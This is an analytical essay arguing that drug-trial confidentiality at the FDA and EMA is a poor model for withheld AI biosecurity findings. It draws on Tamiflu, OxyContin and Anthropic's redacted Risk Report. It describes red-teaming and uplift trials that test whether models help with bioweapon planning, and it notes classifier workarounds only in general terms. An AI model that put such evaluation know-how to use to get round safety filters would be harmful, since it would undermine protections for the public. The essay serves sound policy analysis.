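# Why Drug-Trial Confidentiality Is a Poor Model for Withheld AI Biosecurity Findings

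## What drug regulators and AI developers keep confidential

Drug regulators and AI developers both hold test results that the public cannot read. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new medicine must give the full record of its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews it, announces a decision, and keeps much of it confidential. AI developers now test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they publish some of the results and withhold others. The drug system is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems, even though the public has lived with secret drug data for decades, because the two systems work differently. Following that precedent would mean having a few trusted reviewers read the withheld AI results and tell everyone else what they concluded.

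### How the FDA reviews a drug

A company may not market a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this kind of system approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the data to decide whether the company may take the next step. Because the company needs the agency's consent, it has a strong reason to follow the agency's wishes about which tests to run and how. It also has to consider its next drug, since new drugs earn more than old ones and each must pass the same agency.

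Before testing a drug in people, a company tests it on animals and registers it with the FDA. Trials in people then usually run in three phases. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives typical sizes for them. Phase 1 involves fewer than 100 people over several months and looks at safety and dosage. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and up to two years, and looks at whether the drug works and at its side effects. Phase 3 can enrol 3,000 volunteers and last from one to four years. The FDA must approve a trial's plan before it starts, and agency staff and the company agree in advance on the endpoints, the outcomes that will count as success. An endpoint might be survival, or a substitute that can be measured sooner, such as tumour shrinkage. Agreeing on endpoints beforehand makes it harder for a company to search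 its results afterwards for the measure that makes the drug look best.

When the trials finish, the company combines the results with its manufacturing data in a new drug application, which Carpenter and Ezell describe as massive. FDA specialists review it, and they can inspect the company's records and sites, ask an outside committee for advice, or send the company back for more evidence. European regulators once accepted summaries of trial data where the FDA wanted the data reported in full, but according to Carpenter and Ezell they later moved towards American practice.

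The FDA has about 18,000 staff and, in 2023, had a budget of around $8 billion, roughly half of it from fees paid by the companies it regulates. Even so, Carpenter and Ezell note that a company can hold parts of its Phase 3 records that the agency never sees. Oversight also weakens once a drug is on sale. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that the makers had committed to 85 further studies and had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later. The advice the agency receives is not always disinterested either. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the consulting firm McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while drug companies were paying it to help them sell opioids.

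### What the FDA keeps from the public

US law protects trade secrets, such as the details of a manufacturing process, and confidential commercial information. The latter is business data that a regulator holds but may not publish because release would hurt the company that supplied it. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts both, and the FDA has long treated much of the detailed trial record as confidential commercial information. This protects companies from competitors, who could otherwise read the full file on a drug, especially a failed one, and learn for free what the first company may have spent tens of millions of dollars to find out.

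The FDA publishes only some of the information it collects. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which was writing mainly about medical devices, the agency can demand trial results, patient data and in some cases internal emails, but after approval it releases only a summary of safety and efficacy. For a new drug, it also publishes the approved label and its reviewers' assessments, with confidential passages removed, so a determined doctor can learn a good deal. Outsiders usually learn much less about drugs that never reach the market.

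This is a form of confidential review, in which an independent party reads the full record and publishes only its conclusions. Not everyone accepts it, even for drugs. The legal scholars Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski argued in 2021 that the FDA can and should disclose confidential data on medicines and vaccines. In a few cases, including that of the influenza drug Tamiflu, outsiders have obtained trial reports that a company had withheld.

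### How developers test for biological risk

An AI-bio finding is a result about how much an AI system could help someone make or use a biological weapon. Developers test for this because the biological knowledge that makes a model useful for medicine may also help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists three methods in its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*: benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies.

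A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure went wrong, that testers use to score models. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat and make it easy to compare models. However, the score measures how well a model answers and doesn't show what a person could do with the answers.

Red-teaming comes from computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker. In biology, specialists question the model as a malicious user might and judge whether its replies would help. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this method lets them follow up a worrying answer. The result depends heavily on who the experts are and what occurs to them. Carpenter and Ezell compare the method with the stress tests that banks and regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a bad enough fall in house prices because nobody had thought of one.

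Uplift is the extra success a person has at a harmful task with AI, compared with the same person without it. Researchers cannot observe uplift directly, because one person cannot make the same first attempt both with and without help. They estimate it with an uplift trial, which works like a drug trial with the model in place of the drug. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI on a safe stand-in for a dangerous task, then compare how well the two groups do. The group without AI is used to estimate the counterfactual, meaning how the other group would have done without help.

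Some invented numbers show what a short public statement can leave out. Suppose that 30 of 100 volunteers complete the task with the model and 20 of 100 complete it without. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} \approx 0.06$$

or about 6 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +22. A developer could truthfully report that the trial found no statistically significant uplift. The same data are compatible with a model that doubles the success rate. A reader who has the counts can see this at once, and a reader who has only the sentence cannot. The Frontier Model Forum does ask public reports to mention concerns about statistical power, the chance that a study of a given size will detect a real effect.

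Results from any of the three methods also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Testers who try a few simple prompts may get a low score from a model that would do far better with additional training or the right software tools. Without knowing what the testers did, an outsider cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing.

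### What developers publish and withhold

The usual reason for withholding AI-bio findings is that they may be information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for true information whose spread could enable harm. The forum adds the attention hazard, the risk that a report on misuse draws someone's attention to a possibility they had not considered. Its brief sorts the contents of an evaluation by how widely they should be shared.

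| Who may read it | What the forum would let them read |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question and scientific domain; methods in outline; participants' backgrounds; models tested; example tasks; analysis method; headline findings; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat models (who might attack, and how); detailed methods; detailed analysis of results; how testers enhanced the model |
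| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model; training data; private datasets |

These recommendations come from the firms whose results are at issue, and the forum calls them preliminary. Many experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, but the forum found too little consensus and put that information in the middle group. The brief would also keep training data private partly for proprietary reasons, and it lets developers withhold benchmarks that they built and regard as their property. An outsider who finds a gap in a published report will often be unable to tell whether the missing information was hazardous or proprietary.

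The forum also ties disclosure to the result. When testers conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, some experts want them to publish more, so that others can check the claim. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is a sensible way to treat a hazard, but it makes alarming findings harder for outsiders to check than reassuring ones, and testers can make mistakes in both.

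Practice is less orderly than the table suggests. Carpenter and Ezell describe frontier developers' documentation as inconsistent and incomplete, and say some internal testing may never be documented. If so, even a reviewer with full access to the files would lack some of the evidence.

### The case for copying the FDA

There is a good argument for treating AI biosecurity findings the way regulators treat drug-trial data. Few people who take a prescription drug have read its trial data, and few could make sense of it. They rely on a competent reviewer with no stake in the sale, who has seen the whole record and had the power to refuse approval. Similarly, most citizens could not judge a virology benchmark, but they want to know whether the model is dangerous and whether the safeguards are good enough. If a reviewer of the FDA's quality read everything and published its verdict, outsiders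 would lose little by not seeing the data. They might even be safer, because a published drug file mostly helps competitors, while a published AI-bio file could help an attacker. On this view, the case for confidentiality is stronger for AI than for drugs, where people already accept it.

Such a reviewer could also start work before the report is finished. Like the FDA, it could approve the test plan beforehand, agree with the developer on what result would count as crossing a threshold, and inspect the work. It would deal with the same few developers on every new model, so they would have a reason to be honest with it. The industry is already familiar with privileged readers, since the forum's middle group of readers includes government agencies and third parties.

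Most people who invoke the FDA, however, are thinking of its approval process rather than its confidentiality rules. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in the 2010s, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two co-authors have called for FDA-style trials. In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing that AI should go through a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment. When a federal agency invited comments on AI accountability that year, 43 submissions mentioned the FDA as an inspiration. *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, likens today's frontier AI to the snake-oil trade that preceded drug regulation.

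The Ada Lovelace Institute used a literature review and interviews with 20 experts to work out in detail how FDA-style regulation could apply to AI. It recommended an approval gate for foundation models (general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4), with third-party audits and the burden of proof on the developer. It concedes that the sample was small and that many of the interviewees may favour the FDA model. *Certified Safe* (2024) also urges serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI and counts the FDA as a success of that approach.

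The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It argues that the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. But it praises the FDA for forcing companies to produce evidence, and contrasts this with company red-teaming, a "black-boxed process" in which firms choose their own measures.

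Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug approval transfers easily to AI, because they argue it depends on conditions that AI may not meet. Regulators can identify a drug because its molecule stays the same, whereas users can retrain or extend an AI model after its release. Regulators also know roughly what can go wrong with a drug, having measured harms such as liver damage for decades in samples large enough for ordinary statistics. For catastrophic AI risks, there is neither a settled list of harms nor a way to assign probabilities to them. A drug company can hardly hide a trial, while a developer may be able to hide a model. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing and experience with lighter rules might reduce these obstacles, and they say they have not shown approval regulation to be impossible.

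The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI but prefers it to what the White House was doing that summer. An executive order had set up nominally voluntary testing of frontier models. Officials then used export controls against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic shut down its Fable and Mythos models and had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. Cato objects that officials published neither a standard nor their reasons, which left no means of appeal. This objection has force even for people who don't share Cato's general dislike of regulation, because an outsider can dispute a decision based on secret data if the reviewer explains it, but not if the explanation is secret too.

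These writers say little about confidentiality itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute comes closest. It wants the law to require an AI regulator to protect trade secrets, proposes graded access for outside evaluators, and warns that companies under investigation could use secrecy claims as a loophole. It justifies secrecy on commercial grounds or by the risk of a model leaking, not by the danger of publishing hazardous test results. Carpenter and Ezell ask what a regulator can see, but not what it may tell the public. The AI Now Institute treats the FDA mainly as a way for knowledge about drugs to reach the public, and leaves open which audiences AI documentation should serve. The Frontier Model Forum discusses hazardous results throughout its brief but never mentions the FDA. Anyone comparing the two kinds of secrecy therefore has to work from particular cases in both fields.

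### A test for any such arrangement

Confidential review does no damage as long as the reviewers are right, so the test of it is whether someone can find and correct a mistaken finding. A developer might conclude that a model gives an attacker no useful help when it does, or might raise an alarm over a harmless model and keep a valuable tool from researchers. To find the error, someone needs enough of the record, enough skill and some reason to look. Correcting it also requires a way to make the developer or the regulator act.

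Three differences between drugs and AI limit how well drug-trial confidentiality works as a model for withheld AI biosecurity findings. Companies and regulators keep drug data secret mainly to protect a business, while AI developers may withhold a biosecurity finding because it could help an attacker. Doctors can count the patients a harmful drug injures, but a wrong finding about biological weapons may have no visible effect until someone attempts an attack. Researchers can reanalyse an old drug trial with methods that have changed little since the company ran it, whereas tests of AI models go out of date almost as fast as the models do.

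## Tamiflu trial reports and opioid tampering tests

The influenza drug Tamiflu is the best-known case of outsiders obtaining trial data that a company had kept secret. Opioid painkillers raise a different problem, because a full account of how testers defeated a tamper-resistant tablet could help someone misuse it. The FDA applies the same disclosure rules to both, and those rules mainly protect companies from competitors.

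### How Cochrane obtained the Tamiflu reports

The Swiss company Roche sells oseltamivir under the brand name Tamiflu. The FDA approved it for adults in 1999, and governments later stockpiled it for a pandemic. They hoped it would speed recovery and, far more important to planners, prevent pneumonia and hospitalization.

In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, researchers working with Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of medical trials, were updating their review of Tamiflu and similar drugs. The previous version had found that Tamiflu reduced complications, but Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that this finding came from a Roche-funded paper that pooled ten trials, only two of which had appeared in full in journals. The researchers asked Roche for the rest. Roche offered access if they signed a confidentiality agreement, and they declined. In effect,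 Roche was offering confidential review by reviewers it chose.

The researchers wanted the clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of each trial that a company submits to regulators. A journal article may describe a trial in ten pages, while a clinical study report can run to thousands and includes the trial's plan, its statistical methods and a full account of side effects. The BMJ, a medical journal, campaigned for the reports' release. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews drugs for the European Union, handed over some of them in 2011, and Roche released the rest in 2013.

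Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) used these reports, from both published and unpublished trials, along with regulators' comments, in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. They found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms in adults by 16.8 hours (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 25.1). In otherwise healthy children, it shortened them by 29 hours, according to *A comparison of national seasonal influenza treatment guidelines across the Asia Pacific*. Jefferson and colleagues did not find that the drug reduced hospital admissions, and they judged the evidence on pneumonia too weak to draw a conclusion, partly because the trials had not defined it consistently.

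Other researchers disputed this reading. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* notes that Cochrane relied only on an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone who entered a trial, including people whose flu-like symptoms had some other cause. A later analysis, which Roche funded through an unrestricted grant, also looked separately at patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. Its authors found a benefit of about a day in the confirmed cases and none in the others. The two results are easy to reconcile. If a share $p$ of the patients have influenza and the drug does nothing for the rest, then

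$$\text{average benefit} = p \times \text{benefit in confirmed cases}$$

If two-thirds of patients are infected and each infected patient benefits by 25 hours, the average benefit across all patients is about 17 hours. These figures are invented to illustrate how the two analyses can agree. A doctor who prescribes on symptoms alone should expect roughly the average, while a doctor with a quick and reliable test can expect the larger figure for patients who test positive.

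It is harder to tell whether Tamiflu reduces hospital admissions, because few people in these trials were admitted. The Roche-funded analysis reported fewer admissions among people with confirmed influenza. In 2023, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* used Roche's clinical study reports, from an open database that the BMJ maintains, and did not find a reduction. The reports had been released a decade earlier, so the researchers did not need anyone's permission to use them. Experts still disagree about Tamiflu, but all of them can now read the evidence.

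The FDA's approved label for Tamiflu stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications, which is close to what Cochrane later concluded. The case therefore doesn't show that drug regulators misread the data. Other public health bodies nevertheless recommended the drug partly to prevent complications. The FDA's cautious conclusion, based on confidential data, had little effect on people who could not see the evidence.

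### How Europe tests a claim of commercial secrecy

The Tamiflu campaign was one of several disputes over European trial data. Two researchers from the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen had asked the EMA for trial reports on two anti-obesity drugs. When the agency refused, they complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies. After the Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2010, the agency announced that it did not consider trial data commercially confidential and released a substantial amount of it, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *Transparency of Pre-Clinical and Clinical Trial Data in the EU*.

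At that stage an outsider still had to ask for each document. In October 2014 the agency's management board adopted Policy 0070, under which the agency publishes trial reports online without a request. The policy covers applications that companies submitted from January 2015 onwards, including those they later withdrew. The agency posted the first reports in October 2016. The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the following year and describes how the agency decides what to hide.

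The agency treats information as commercially confidential only if it is not already public and its disclosure could undermine the company's "legitimate economic interest". The company marks the passages it wants to remove from its own reports and justifies each one in a table, and the agency accepts or rejects each proposal. According to a summary of the guidance companies must follow on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the agency starts from the view that most clinical information is not confidential, wants a specific reason for each deletion, and expects companies to black out particular words or figures rather than whole pages.

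In the first year the agency published reports on 50 medicines, from 54 regulatory procedures. The table shows what happened to the commercial redactions that companies proposed.

| Unit | Published | Company proposed a redaction | Agency accepted a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 54 | 28 | 19 |
| Documents | 3,279 | 145 | 48 |
| Individual passages | not counted | 454 | 109 |
| Pages | 1,308,244 | not counted | 134 |

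The 134 pages are about 0.01% of the total. The agency rejected 76% of the passages that companies wanted to remove, and could give more than one reason for each. Its most common reason, given 216 times, was that the company's justification was insufficient. In 172 instances the information was already public, which suggests that companies had not checked, and in 57 the agency cited the public interest. The clinical passages it agreed to remove mostly concerned laboratory methods, future development plans and contracts with suppliers, which have little to do with whether a drug works.

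Some of these rejections probably reflect inexperience, since this was the first year and a company may have had a genuine secret but explained it badly. Even so, about three in four of these companies' secrecy claims failed when an outsider with the full text checked them.

The 0.01% figure counts only commercial redactions, not the details companies altered or removed because they might identify patients. The policy covers clinical documents, so it never applied to most of a company's manufacturing file. The agency also does not publish the individual patient data needed for a full reanalysis. Mondaq's *EMA Relaunches Policy 0070 on Publication of Clinical Data for Medicinal Products* reports that this is unlikely to start soon. Researchers can use the website to check a company's reasoning and tables of results, but they usually cannot rerun the analysis from the raw records.

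The system also takes a lot of work. The agency contacted companies six months before their documents were due, and it sent back 14 of the 54 packages at the first check. It could not meet its own target of publishing within 60 days of a decision. In 2018, the agency suspended the policy as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It kept publishing data on COVID-19 products and used that experience to simplify the procedure, according to Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies Ahead Of Relaunching Clinical Data Transparency*. The wider policy restarted in stages from September 2023. For about five years, the agency published few new reports on ordinary medicines because it lacked the staff.

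### When commercial secrecy expires in the United States

The FDA publishes less than its European counterpart, but US law limits how long some information can stay secret. The agency's regulation, 21 CFR 314.430 (2016), sets a separate disclosure timetable for each part of a drug application.

| When | What the public can get |
|---|---|
| Before approval | Nothing, and the FDA will not confirm that the application exists. If its existence is already public, the commissioner may release a summary for a specific purpose, such as an open meeting of advisers |
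| On approval | Summaries of the safety and effectiveness data, reports of adverse reactions without names, correspondence between the FDA and the company, and study protocols that contain no commercial secrets |
| After certain later events | The full safety and effectiveness data, on request |
| Usually never | Manufacturing methods, formulas, and production and sales figures |

Congress wrote the later events into section 505(l) of the main drug statute (U.S. Code, 2020). Safety and effectiveness data that the company has not already disclosed become available to anyone who asks, "unless extraordinary circumstances are shown", after any of five events: the company gives up trying to get the drug approved; the FDA refuses approval and no appeals remain; the FDA withdraws approval and no appeals remain; the FDA decides that the product does not legally count as a "new drug"; or the FDA approves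 the first generic copy, or reaches the date on which it could have approved one if anybody had applied.

The last event matters most for a successful drug. While a company has the market to itself, a rival might use its trial reports to win approval for a competing product. Once generic manufacturers can enter the market, they can rely on the original trials anyway, so keeping the reports secret is worth much less. The law therefore makes the data public at about the time when the company has least to lose, which gives confidentiality a rough expiry date for the trials, though not for the manufacturing process.

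This arrangement has gaps. Someone has to request the data, which is hard when the FDA will not admit that the application exists. By contrast, the reports that the EMA published in its first year included two withdrawn applications. A company can also argue that it is still working on a failed drug, which would keep the first event from happening. Unlike in Europe, the company does not have to defend its secrets line by line beforehand. According to the FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, when the agency was rewriting its drug application rules decades ago, a commenter on the draft called its category of confidential safety and effectiveness data too broad and wanted companies to index the records they considered confidential. The 2016 text of the disclosure rule contains no such requirement.

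When the FDA declines to approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter describing the deficiencies. For decades the public usually learned of these letters from the company, if at all, and a press release could leave out the agency's main objection. In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 letters for products it had since approved. In September it added 89 for applications it had not approved, and said it would publish new letters soon after sending them.

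The FDA's publication of its non-approval letters has a less secure legal basis than disclosure under section 505(l). The regulation bars the release of data from a pending application beyond a summary. In December 2025 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, was still recommending that the FDA disclose the letters. A table in the group's *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025) cites that regulation as an obstacle, recommends changing it, and notes that Congress may also have to change the statute. If the group is right, the letters are public because the agency's current leaders want them to be, and a later commissioner or a company's lawsuit could stop their publication.

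In each of these arrangements, the company that supplied the data stands to lose the most from disclosure. Roche had some commercial interest in keeping its reports private, and nobody fell ill because Cochrane read them. An official can therefore weigh a firm's loss against the benefit to patients and doctors, and often decide that the benefit is greater. If the official gets it wrong, a company loses some money. Mistakenly releasing an AI-bio finding could instead harm an attacker's victims, so the public has an interest in withholding the finding as well as in releasing it. The danger also has no set end date. It may shrink as the information spreads or as vaccines and other defences improve, but not because a competitor enters the market.

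### Opioids and the missing rule for hazards

A few drug records do contain information that could hurt people. OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's brand of the opioid oxycodone, releases its dose slowly over many hours, but people who misused it learned to get the whole dose at once. In November 2007 Purdue applied for approval of a tablet reformulated to resist tampering, and submitted laboratory studies of how well it did so. The FDA's *Division Director Summary Review for Regulatory Action* (2009) reports that two of the agency's advisory committees discussed the application together in May 2008, and that the FDA then declined to approve it. The committees met again in September 2009, with about 150 people present and 16 speakers in the session for the public, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes* (2009). The agency approved the new tablet in 2010.

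The FDA has discussed its general approach to these tests in public. *Premarket Evaluation of Abuse-Deterrent Properties of Opioid Drug Products* is the transcript of an open meeting it held with outside scientists. An official from the agency's Office of Generic Drugs moderated. Generic manufacturers have an interest in the tests because they have to show that their copies resist tampering as well as the original does. In January 2017 the agency announced another joint meeting of its opioid advisers and opened a public docket for comments (*Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee*, 2017).

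The longest fight over secrecy concerned a different kind of OxyContin data, on whether the new tablet reduced addiction, overdoses and deaths. When the FDA approved the tablet, it told Purdue that it would judge the product on these outcomes, and Purdue collected the data. In 2015 Purdue asked the FDA to act on the results, then withdrew the request one day before the agency's staff were due to publish their evaluation. *Purdue Pulls New OxyContin Application, and Questions Follow* (Fiore, 2015) reports that the company cited a need for more analysis.

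Four years later the data were still secret, even from the FDA's outside advisers. Raeford Brown, a pain specialist at the University of Kentucky, had led the agency's outside panel on reformulated opioids. He told Fortune (2019) that the panel had asked for the data "probably 40 or 50 times" in four or five years and was always refused. If the FDA was treating the data as part of a pending application, its regulation still allowed the commissioner to release a summary for an advisory meeting.

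Advisers finally reviewed the studies in 2020, a decade after approval. Citeline's *OxyContin Abuse Deterrent Formulation Voted Beneficial By FDA Panel, But Questions Remain* reports that they concluded the new tablet had "meaningfully reduced" abuse by routes other than swallowing. They did not find that it had reduced abuse overall or lowered the risk of overdose. These figures could have informed doctors, who may prescribe a tablet more freely if they believe it is safer, without teaching abusers anything useful. The advisers were a kind of confidential reviewer, but they had no power to make Purdue or the FDA show them the record.

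Test results that show how to defeat an opioid tablet's tamper resistance are a better comparison with AI biosecurity findings. The FDA has an obvious reason to keep such details from people who would abuse the drug, but it is hard to find a rule that lets it withhold them on that basis. Under section 314.430, the FDA may withhold a study protocol if it contains trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and a laboratory procedure if it also serves no regulatory purpose. Formulas and manufacturing methods stay private because they are valuable to competitors. The section has no exemption for information that could help someone misuse a drug.

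The phrase "extraordinary circumstances" might cover such a case, but the regulation does not define it, and for data that would become public at approval, the company must show that the circumstances exist. The Freedom of Information Act also has no general exemption for dangerous information. It protects classified national security material and some law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone, but a drug company's laboratory report does not fit easily into either category.

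So if the FDA has withheld tampering methods to protect the public, it has most likely done so under an exemption meant to protect companies. This is an inference from the rules and does not prove what officials did in any particular case. The FDA's published reviews could help settle the question, because the agency prints a code beside each deletion to identify the legal exemption, and Exemption 4 is the commercial one. But a reader who saw that code beside a deleted tampering result still could not tell whether the official was worried about competitors or drug abuse.

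The commercial rule may often protect the public by accident. A company that has spent years on a tamper-resistant tablet does not want rivals to learn its weak points, so the hazardous details will often be the commercially valuable ones too. But this protection is unreliable. The rule restrains the FDA, not the company, which can still publish its own test results if it thinks they will help sales. Results that nobody could profit from, such as those from a test that a university ran and gave to the agency, might not be protected. The European standard would also require a company to show harm to its economic interest, and harm to the public would not be enough.

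The expiry rule causes the most trouble. If tampering studies count as safety and effectiveness data, as they probably do, section 505(l) makes them available on request once a generic copy could be approved, unless someone shows extraordinary circumstances. That timing makes sense for a commercial secret but not for a hazard, because a method of defeating a tablet's tamper resistance is still just as useful to an abuser once a generic becomes possible. It may be more useful if cheaper tablets with the same weakness are about to go on sale.

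Rules for AI-bio findings that copied these would have the same fault. A reviewer applying them could ask whether publication would hurt the company, but would have no way to keep a dangerous result private if it had no commercial value. The reviewer would also have no reason to release a harmless result that embarrassed the developer until its commercial value had run out. A single redaction can also serve both commercial and safety reasons, a difficulty that also arises with Anthropic's report on biological risk.

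## Anthropic's redacted biological risk report and its outside reviewers

The closest AI counterpart to a confidential drug review is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers the catastrophic risks of the company's own models. Anthropic redacted some passages from the public version and let a few outside organisations see more. It wrote the report under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules, and plans to issue a new report every three to six months. No regulator had to accept the report before Anthropic could go on selling its models.

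In its biological risk report, Anthropic gives test results, describes the safeguards around its models, and uses both to rate the remaining risk. Outsiders therefore have its reasoning to check as well as its data.

### Two claims about biological weapons

Anthropic assesses the threats from known and new weapons separately. The first threat is that an individual or small group with modest resources uses a model to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic rated this risk from its models as "very low but not negligible". The second is that a better-resourced team, perhaps with expert members, develops a new weapon capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic rated that risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. Each rating covers both the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models and the total risk if every developer behaved as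 Anthropic does.

Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels to decide how heavily to protect them. ASL-2 means ordinary protection, while ASL-3 adds filters and tighter security for models that might give real help with a weapon. The February report compares the most capable model at each level, Claude Opus 4.6 at ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Anthropic substituted another model's result where it had not run a test on one of these two, or where the other model had scored higher.

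| Test | ASL-3 models | ASL-2 models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of help with planning to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the control group's score (Opus 4) | 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) | Anthropic's warning line: 2.8 times |
| First long virology task | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) | Warning line: 0.8 |
| Second long virology task | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | 0.635 (Sonnet 4) | Warning line: 0.8 |
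| Virology questions with images | 0.483 (Opus 4.6) | 0.397 (Sonnet 3.7) | Human experts: 0.221 |
| Four general laboratory benchmarks | Above the human score on all four | Near it on three, well below on one | Human score |

The trial in the first row is the most direct evidence of uplift. Participants had two days to draft a plan. One group could use the internet but no Claude model, and the other had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. All the participants made critical errors. Dividing the two ends of the Opus 4 range by the control score gives

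$$\frac{0.63-0.13}{0.25}=2.0 \qquad \frac{0.63+0.13}{0.25}\approx 3.0$$

so the warning line of 2.8 falls inside the range, even before anyone allows for uncertainty in the control score. Anthropic's table does not state how many people took part, or whether the 13 points are a standard error or a confidence interval. An FDA reviewer would know both.

The missing details did little harm in this case, because Anthropic was not using the result to reassure anyone. It had already decided it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protection for Opus 4, and it has since required that protection for every model of similar or greater general ability. It did not run the trial on Opus 4.6, because it saves these expensive trials for less capable models whose need for ASL-3 protection is in doubt. That is a reasonable use of money, but it leaves the public without a measured uplift for the model the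 report is mainly about.

Anthropic also admits that it cannot easily translate these scores into real-world danger. It does not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters, and it has to test its models on safe stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

The evidence on novel weapons is more mixed. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on creative biology questions on which people with PhDs averaged 0.14. It also passed the lower threshold on all six computational biology tasks and the upper threshold on three. Anthropic weighs these results against the judgement of human experts. In one trial, PhD-level scientists used the model to work out a difficult virology protocol, and their answers contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the danger. Experts who questioned the model for two days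 found it useful for searching the literature and producing ideas quickly, but poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones.

Anthropic's rating for known weapons depends on its safeguards. It concedes that its best models may be dangerous but argues that the safeguards will hold. The main ones are classifiers, automatic filters that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous answers. Anthropic has not extended these filters to everything a developer of novel weapons might want, partly because wider filters could hold back useful biology. Its rating for novel weapons depends almost entirely on the model not yet being good enough to help develop them.

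### What Anthropic removed

In the same month, Anthropic published a companion document about Opus 4.6, the *Sabotage Risk Report*. Its introduction gives two grounds for removing text. Some passages, in the company's view, "would directly increase misuse-related risk", and others would reveal "commercially sensitive or proprietary information". Anthropic invokes the second ground only where the public benefit of disclosure would not justify the loss. European regulators weigh the public interest similarly when a drug company claims a commercial secret.

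Anthropic redacts the Risk Report on nearly the same grounds, which it calls "public safety considerations" and "intellectual property protection", and it usually labels each redaction with one of them. The section on known weapons has ten redactions, and the section on novel weapons has none.

| What the missing text concerns | Number of gaps | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Which users are exempt from the filters, and how Anthropic vets them | 3 | Public safety |
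| The programme that pays outsiders to find ways around the filters | 1 | Public safety |
| Monitoring of online black markets and leaked credentials | 1 | Public safety |
| An entire subsection on safeguards | 1 | Public safety |
| How far known workarounds weaken the model | 1 | Public safety |
| An attacker who steals a model and releases it without safeguards | 1 | Public safety |
| One of five changes to the safeguards since 2025 | 1 | None |
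| One of eight ways an attacker might get sustained help | 1 | None |

A reader can therefore tell which ground Anthropic claims for eight of the ten passages, and none of the eight is withheld as intellectual property. Anthropic uses that label elsewhere, in an appendix on how much Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor. The two unlabeled redactions could be for public safety, intellectual property, or both. Public safety is the likelier reason for hiding a route an attacker might take, but a change to the safeguards could also be a trade secret.

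Even when a redaction is labeled, readers cannot tell whether the claim behind it is right. When European drug companies had to justify each commercial redaction to an official who had the full text, about three in four of their claims failed. Anthropic decides for itself what to remove and asks reviewers to comment. It also withholds some facts without marking a gap. For example, it does not name a "major life sciences company" that may have up to 10,000 employees exempt from the filters. The customer may want privacy, or Anthropic may not want to show thieves whose credentials are worth stealing.

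None of the marked gaps is in the tables of test results, so the AI-bio findings were published without visible cuts. Most of the missing text concerns safeguards, which the argument about known weapons depends on. Outsiders can therefore see much of the evidence that Anthropic's models are capable, but only part of the evidence that the protections work. The public safety label is easy to believe for details of safeguards, since a bank has similar reasons to publish its accounts but not the details of its alarms.

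The test results have a different weakness because Anthropic publishes them as summaries, which omit details without marking the omissions. For example, the Risk Report leaves out the number of participants in the planning trial without noting that it is missing. In this respect the report is closer to a journal article than to a clinical study report. Even a reader with the unredacted report would need the underlying records to check the summaries.

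### What METR and SecureBio could add

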